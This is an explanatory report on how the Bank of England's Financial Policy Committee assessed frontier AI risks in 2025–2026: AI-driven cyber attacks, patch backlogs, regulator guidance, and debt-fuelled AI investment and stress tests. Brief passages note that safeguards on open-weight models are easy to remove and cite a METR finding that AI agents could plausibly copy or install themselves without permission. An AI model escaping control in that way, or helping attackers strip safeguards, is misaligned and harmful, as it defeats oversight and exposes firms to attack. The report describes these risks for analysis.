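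In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and gave access only to selected organisations. Insurance Journal reported Bailey's suggestion that the company might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". In June Breeden told central bankers, "We were surprised this Spring," and warned them to prepare for more surprises. She argued that central banks should also use AI to change how they work.

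Breeden's concern was partly about the pace of progress. The research organisation METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete by how long the tasks would take a human expert. In March 2025 it estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. By early 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled about every four months since 2023, an eightfold increase each year. The latest models could complete tasks that would take an expert 16 hours, but only in about half of their attempts.

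The FPC devoted a chapter of its July 2026 Financial Stability Report to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The chapter relied heavily on tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that evaluates advanced models. Two years earlier, such models could complete only short, self-contained cyber tasks. By mid-2026 they could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable systems with little human help. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 analysed unfamiliar software in under 11 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert.

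Recent models had also completed both of AISI's harder simulations, in which a model attacks a small company network. No earlier model had completed either. But the networks were undefended, and the FPC cautioned that these results did not show that AI could reliably attack well-defended targets. It added that progress was too fast for firms to assume this would remain true.

### Why finding more flaws is a problem in itself

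AI could disrupt the financial system even without a break-in at a well-defended bank. When someone finds a flaw in widely used software, the supplier writes a fix, called a patch, and every customer has to install it. The July report cited several signs that AI was greatly increasing the number of known flaws. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by 22 May, although it had reported only 1,596 to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number.

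These discoveries make software safer once everyone has installed the patches. Until then, an attacker can use a known flaw against anyone who has not. A bank cannot install every patch immediately, because it must first check which systems the flaw affects and test that the patch does not break something else. The CrowdStrike failure shows what can happen when a faulty update, in that case to security software, reaches many organisations at the same time.

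The balance also depends on how many flaws firms can deal with, since an attacker may need only one serious flaw that a firm has left open. Suppose a bank learns of 100 flaws a week and fixes all of them. If AI raises discoveries to 150 a week and better tools let the bank fix 120, its backlog still grows by 30 a week, to more than 1,500 after a year.

Some attackers will find it hard to use the best models because developers restrict access to them or add safeguards that block harmful requests, and because heavy use can be expensive. The FPC thought these barriers would delay misuse but were unlikely to prevent it indefinitely. Criminals might get around the safeguards or steal a model. They could also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to AISI, open-weight models may be only four to eight months behind the best restricted models, and their safeguards are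 often easy to remove.

### The FPC's three scenarios

The FPC described three indicative scenarios, which depend on how quickly models improve, how soon attackers get them and how fast firms adapt. In all three, firms have to install patches much faster than before, so mistakes become more common.

In the best case, the models' ability to attack does not improve rapidly, few attackers get access and firms adapt in time. The backlog of flaws stays broadly stable. Firms still face constant pressure to make changes, and some patches cause outages. Firms may also come to rely on a handful of AI companies for their defences, which would create another dependence on shared suppliers.

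In a second scenario, models improve but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets by themselves. The largest banks protect themselves, while smaller firms and suppliers fall behind. The danger to the financial system then comes mainly from the suppliers and infrastructure that firms share. An attacker might break into a small software supplier that serves dozens of banks, or the supplier might shut down its service as a precaution. An attack on a telephone or electricity network could also stop banks from operating, however good their own security is.

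In the worst case, models improve rapidly, attackers soon obtain them and firms cannot keep up. Attackers could exploit the same flaw at several banks and suppliers at once. Firms might have to install emergency patches without testing them, and suppliers might not be able to help all their customers at the same time. Payments and trading could stop. If nobody could tell how far the damage had spread, people might lose confidence even in firms attackers had not reached.

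### What changed after July

In August, Bailey warned the G20 in a letter that AI models were getting better at exploiting weaknesses, as TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability* reported. By November, the FPC considered cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability, according to the Bank of England. The committee cited advances in AI agents and open-weight models since July, and said reliance on common technologies and providers was deepening the connections between firms. In the 2026 AI Survey, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

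The advances in agents and open-weight models make July's caution about well-defended targets less reassuring. That caution rested partly on the fact that AISI's tests had no active defenders, whereas a large bank has staff who watch for intruders and can cut them off. The FPC also cited a May report by METR, which found that AI agents at leading developers could plausibly install or copy themselves without permission, but not robustly.

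Neither point was likely to remain true for long. AISI had noted that its tests might understate the models' abilities. The FPC added that the abilities models still lacked were closely related to ones that had improved quickly, such as recovering from errors and completing long tasks.

Cost may not deter attackers either, because models have become much cheaper to run. If open-weight models continue to trail the leading models by four to eight months, by early 2027 they could match the restricted models described in the July report, but without the safeguards. The best of the FPC's three scenarios now looks less likely, because it assumed that models would not rapidly get better at cyber attacks. The amount of harm will depend more on the defences of firms and their suppliers.

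### The defences regulators want

On 15 May 2026, two months before the July report, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber security, of which RegAlert's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026) gives a summary. It asked firms to act in five areas:

- Boards and senior managers should understand the risks well enough to direct spending, including on old systems that suppliers no longer support.
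- Firms should find, rank and fix flaws faster and in greater numbers, using automation where appropriate.
- They should know which outside software and services they use, including open-source components, and be ready to fix flaws in them.
- They should limit access to their systems and data, and consider automated defences that can respond as fast as an AI attacker.
- They should be able to respond to an attack and recover quickly.

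Most of this was already good practice. The banking trade body UK Finance concluded that firms faced the same underlying risks as before but had less time to manage them. Acting quickly is particularly hard for small firms, which have fewer specialists. In its July report, the Bank of England therefore supported shared tools, including plans by the intelligence agency GCHQ for a national system that would use AI to defend against attacks.

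The FPC also asked whether firms should prepare to recover from worse attacks than they had planned for. A bank could practise rebuilding its systems from blank computers in an isolated environment, in case attackers damage both the originals and the backups. A stand-in facility could also provide a minimum service, such as basic payments, while the bank makes repairs. A bank may never recoup the cost of either measure, although other banks and their customers would also benefit if it recovered quickly.

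Since July, the Bank has run a forum where regulators, the National Cyber Security Centre and firms with access to advanced models share information about threats and defences. In October an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider. On 2 December the PRA's chief executive, Katharine Braddick, urged banks and insurers to plan for possible weaknesses in the encryption that protects payments and customer data, because advances in AI had made its future security less certain. The regulators did not change the deadlines for moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, according to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026).

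In November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA opened a consultation on how firms should manage cyber risk, with responses due by 26 February 2027. One proposal is that boards take responsibility for this risk (Shepherd, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, 2026). The proposed guidance explains how existing requirements apply to cyber security and would add no new rules. The regulators also published separate, non-binding practices on AI and cyber risk, in which they warn that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack (Financial News, *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch*, 2026).

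## AI share prices and borrowing, and the dispute over stress tests

The April 2025 report was mainly about how banks, insurers and traders use AI. But a bank that uses no AI can still lose money because of it, for example if it has lent to a company that builds data centres. The FPC began warning about this kind of risk in October 2025, and by November 2026 it was among the committee's main concerns.

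### From share prices to debt

In October 2025, the FPC warned that AI companies' share prices could fall sharply. It published a fuller analysis that December, as Breeden later told the Treasury Committee. By then, according to the Bank of England, US share valuations were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble, which burst in 2000, and UK valuations were close to their most stretched since the 2008 crisis.

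Business Recorder's *UK banks can handle financial unrest amid AI fears* describes the December warning as stronger than October's. Debt was one reason for greater concern. Large technology companies had paid for most AI investment with their own cash, but the FPC cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years. It expected about half of this to come from outside the companies, mostly as debt.

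When a company's share price falls, its shareholders lose money, but its debts do not grow. If a company cannot pay the interest on its debts, its lenders lose money too. The Edge Singapore reported that the FPC had already seen early warning signs in the price of insurance against default by companies borrowing to invest in AI.

AI companies' investment plans then grew faster than analysts had expected. In December 2025 analysts forecast that the five "hyperscalers" (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which run huge data centres) would invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026 the forecast was over $1 trillion, according to the Bank of England. At the end of 2025 the five companies accounted for 3% of outstanding dollar bonds from US borrowers with good credit ratings. Between January and early May 2026 they issued over 15% of new bonds of this kind.

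Riskier borrowing also increased. Excluding refinancing, AI companies issued 41% of new US high-yield bonds (those from companies with weaker credit ratings) in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, they made up only 1% of a leading index of such bonds. The OECD estimates that AI investment accounted for 34% of private credit (loans from investment funds rather than banks) in 2025, up from 9% in 2024.

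In November the Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). With chipmakers and data centre operators included, AI companies were borrowing more than the UK government. In October the Bank had put AI debt issued so far that year at about $450 billion (Dina, *‘Not everybody always wins’*, 2026). That figure must cover more borrowers or more kinds of debt than the $305 billion.

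### Are the shares too expensive?

In one measure, the FPC compares shares with government bonds. For example, if shares cost 40 times their average annual earnings over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation, those annual earnings equal 2.5% of the price. If a government bond pays 2% above inflation, shares offer only half a percentage point more, although they are much riskier. In July 2026 this gap for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was approaching levels last seen in the dot-com bubble.

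The measure uses past earnings, so it can make fast-growing companies look too expensive. But the FPC found a similar result using forecasts of earnings three years ahead. Even without the 30 shares most affected by AI, the original measure was around its lowest since 2007, so enthusiasm about AI cannot be the only reason US shares were expensive.

AI companies accounted for about half the value of the S&P 500 in June 2026, up from about a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 makes up about half the value of the world's listed shares, so many pension savers who have never chosen to invest in AI have a large stake in it.

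Share prices have since fallen and partly recovered. Morningstar reported that companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a US index with many technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week of November 2026. The FPC still considered valuations high on some measures, according to *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報.

### Circular financing and hidden debts

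In November 2026 the FPC described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when a company provides the money that its own customers spend on its products.

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer earns another $2 billion from customers who use its models. The developer spends all $12 billion on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $12 billion of sales, but only $2 billion of that came from those customers. Investors see rapid growth and bid up the chipmaker's shares, which makes it easier for the chipmaker to invest again. If it stops investing, its sales to the developer fall to $2 billion.

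This can still be a good investment. If the developer attracts enough paying customers, it will eventually be able to buy chips without the chipmaker's help, and the chipmaker will own a share of a valuable company. But outsiders cannot easily tell from the sales figures how much demand there really is. The two companies also depend on each other, so bad news about one hurts both.

Borrowing is opaque partly because some companies keep it off their balance sheets. For example, a technology company might ask a separate company to borrow $20 billion and build a data centre, which the technology company promises to rent. The debt does not appear on the technology company's balance sheet, but the lenders depend on its rent. If demand falls and the technology company can cancel the lease after five years, the lenders may take the loss, unless the technology company has guaranteed the debt and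 must cover it. An outsider would have to read the contracts to know who would bear the loss.

The Bank estimated in November that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded $4 trillion. The commitments can include future rent and purchases, so not all of this total is borrowing.

Another weakness is that the loans may outlast the value of what they finance. Most AI debt so far runs for more than ten years and has paid for data centre buildings rather than chips. A building may lose much of its value if it cannot supply the power or cooling that newer chips need. Chips may become outdated even sooner, though shortages have kept older ones in demand. JP Morgan estimated that AI chips could need over $2 trillion of funding in five years, but many lenders prefer to lend for longer than a chip is likely to stay useful.

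### How a fall could reach UK households

Any news that makes investors expect lower profits from AI could start a fall in AI share prices. A conflict or natural disaster in East Asia might interrupt the supply of chips, or a shortage of electricity might delay data centres. Businesses might adopt AI more slowly than investors assume, perhaps because using it for complex tasks costs too much.

Investors who have borrowed may then have to sell, as hedge funds did in the government bond market in March 2026. Hedge funds' borrowing from banks to invest in shares had grown by about 40% in the year to mid-2026, and their holdings had become more concentrated in sectors such as chipmaking. Some exchange-traded funds, which investors can buy and sell like shares, also borrow to multiply their gains, and they too have to sell after prices fall. These funds held about $200 billion in the US, compared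 with $15 trillion in share funds that do not borrow.

Hedge funds that lose money on AI shares may sell government bonds to raise cash, which raises governments' borrowing costs. Lenders to AI companies take losses and become more cautious about lending to anyone, so a British manufacturer with no connection to AI may have to pay more for a loan or go without one. Households' pensions and savings fall in value, and some people may lose their jobs as companies cut back.

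Bank staff estimated the size of these effects in a scenario published in July 2026. In the scenario, investors lower their expectations of AI's productivity and profits, and US shares fall by 45% over six quarters. The extra interest that companies pay compared with governments rises by 3.5 percentage points, and UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. Higher borrowing costs for companies cause about 50% of the response in the UK, and falling share prices about 36%. This helps explain why the FPC became more concerned as AI companies took on debt.

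The Bank concluded that UK banks could cope, because they had withstood stress tests in 2024 and 2025 that covered economic damage on this scale. In the 2025 test, banks' main measure of capital fell from 14.5% to 11.0% of risk-weighted assets, and no bank had to raise more capital.

But UK and US government bond markets kept working well in the scenario, and the FPC acknowledged that the consequences could be worse if they did not. The scenario also predates the borrowing of the second half of 2026. Repeating it with more AI debt could produce larger losses for lenders, although banks might still withstand them.

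### Earnings, growth and jobs

There are good reasons to think a crisis is far from inevitable. AI companies' earnings have grown, and good results helped raise their share prices in early 2026. Most hyperscalers have credit ratings of AA- or higher and little debt relative to their size. Alphabet also raised nearly $85 billion in the second quarter of 2026 by selling shares, so it does not have to repay the money. In July the FPC found little evidence that AI companies' borrowing was making it harder for other businesses to borrow.

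The market falls of November 2026 gave some support to this view. On 10 November, Breeden said the recent fall in AI shares seemed orderly and was not a pressing problem, according to 财闻's *英国央行副行长：近期AI股抛售有序 暂不构成紧迫风险* (2026), a Chinese news report. Much larger losses came the following week. Some hedge funds made the fall worse by reducing their borrowing, but the FPC saw little effect on other markets. The falls were a milder test than the Bank's scenario because prices soon recovered part of their losses.

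In a speech in Zurich on 9 November, Bailey said AI investment was one reason that UK activity had held up better than expected, especially in business services, though he did not estimate the effect (EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026)). He added that the gains investors expect may come late or never, a warning also reported in Alencar's *Bailey warns AI may not ‘live up’ to market expectations* (2026).

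The Bank's policymakers are optimistic about AI in the long run. In June 2026 Breeden said AI looked likely to be the next general-purpose technology, one that changes most of the economy, as electricity did. Higher productivity would increase tax revenue and so make government debts easier to repay. But the FPC thinks demand for money to build data centres may already be raising interest rates around the world, which makes those debts more expensive.

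The effect on jobs is less clear. In December 2025 Bailey told the BBC that AI was likely to displace workers, as the Industrial Revolution had, and that people would need training to move into new work. The FPC left the labour market out of its July 2026 analysis and said the Bank would study it separately. The omission matters because people who lose their jobs may be unable to repay their mortgages.

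AI could cause losses even if it succeeds. In early 2026, shares in software companies fell because investors thought new AI models might replace the companies' products. Investment funds that had lent to software companies also came under pressure. The FPC had left this kind of risk aside in April 2025. The July scenario, in which AI disappoints investors, gives little indication of what would happen if AI quickly replaced many workers or businesses.

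### The European Central Bank's view

The European Central Bank (ECB) reached similar conclusions on 18 November 2026, eight days before the FPC published its report. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes the earnings expectations behind AI share prices as very ambitious and notes that circular financing makes real demand hard to judge. According to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, named "growing exposure to AI" among the reasons risks remained elevated. The ECB also said that competition from cheaper AI models could disappoint investors.

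Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that the ECB compared AI's rapid shift to debt with both the dot-com bubble and the risky mortgage lending that preceded the 2008 crisis. When the dot-com bubble burst, the losses fell mostly on shareholders and the recession was mild, whereas in 2008 they fell on heavily indebted banks and lending collapsed. AI has looked more like the dot-com case so far, but it becomes more like 2008 as borrowing grows.

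Lichtenberg reported that the ECB counted more than $4 trillion in the technology companies' off-balance-sheet commitments alone. The Bank of England's figure, also more than $4 trillion, includes ordinary debts as well, so the two estimates measure different things.

### The Treasury Committee's charge and the Bank's reply

In January 2026, after an inquiry into AI in financial services, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of taking a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, so that firms would be ready for market shocks caused by AI.

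Breeden rejected the charge on 1 April. She listed the Bank's work on AI since 2022 and said the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified". She agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable, but did not promise a separate AI stress test or give a date for one.

Instead, she said that Bank staff were analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, to make sure that the Bank's regular stress tests covered a wide enough range of outcomes. They were also adding AI to tests of how firms cope with cyber attacks and other disruption, and working with foreign partners to simulate herding by AI traders.

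Later in April, the Treasury Select Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, criticised the Treasury's delay in designating critical third parties in her response to the authorities. On 14 July the committee questioned Bailey and three other FPC members about the latest Financial Stability Report (Treasury Select Committee, 2026).

The criticism that the Bank chose to "wait and see" is partly fair. Most of its work on AI has been gathering information and explaining how existing rules apply, and very little has required firms to show that they could survive an AI-related shock. But the Bank did take some action. It had warned about AI share prices before the committee reported, and it published the results of a scenario six months afterwards.

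### Criticism from academics and industry

Jón Daníelsson, an economist at the London School of Economics whose research the April 2025 report cites, has raised a problem with relying on monitoring. In 2024 he and Andreas Uthemann argued that AI could make a financial crisis unfold in minutes or hours rather than days or weeks. They proposed that authorities build their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of financial firms to find out how the firms' systems would react to a shock. They also suggested emergency lending that would start automatically.

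Their work predates the April 2025 report, but it applies to the FPC's approach. A survey every two years and a few meetings with firms cannot help manage a crisis that lasts an hour. However, firms may take more risks if they know that automatic lending will rescue them.

Many financial firms see less need for change. When the Bank and the FCA asked for views in 2022, many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to safe use of AI, though some wanted more guidance. At meetings with the Bank in late 2025, banks and insurers supported the PRA's existing approach and accepted that they would have to manage risks differently as they adopted more complex AI. Detailed rules could soon go out of date, and might discourage a bank from using AI that catches more fraud. But firms save money when regulators ask less of them, so their support does not prove that the existing rules are enough.

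### What a stress test could show

A stress test would not require new rules about how firms use AI. It could reveal things that monitoring cannot, because the firms taking part say what they would do in a crisis. Suppose five banks would each cut their lending to hedge funds by £10 billion if AI shares fell sharply. Each plan may be sensible, and figures on current lending would not show it, but together the banks would withdraw £50 billion when the funds most needed it.

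In its first system-wide exercise, completed in 2024, the Bank asked banks, funds and insurers how they would respond to a market shock. It found that some funds were counting on loans that banks would be unwilling to make. In July 2026 the Bank was running a second exercise, on private markets such as private credit, which finance a growing share of AI investment.

For the AI scenario published that month, Bank staff instead estimated the effects on the economy and compared them with earlier stress tests. This approach cannot show whether a particular bank has lent too much to data centres. A stress test would require firms to look for their exposures to AI companies, which the FPC warned they may struggle to identify in full because some are hidden in funds or complicated loans.

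Regulators could also test the use of AI directly, for example by giving many banks' models the same thousand imaginary loan applications and checking whether the models make the same mistakes. This would help find the shared errors that concerned the FPC in April 2025, which a test of share prices and interest rates would not reveal.

The results published in July cover only a fall in AI share prices and its effects. By early December 2026, the Bank had not published comparable results for the rapid adoption of AI or for herding by AI traders. Business Quarter reported in 2026 that the Bank was planning a stress test on frontier AI. The test's value will depend on its scenario, because banks that can withstand one kind of shock may still be unprepared for another.
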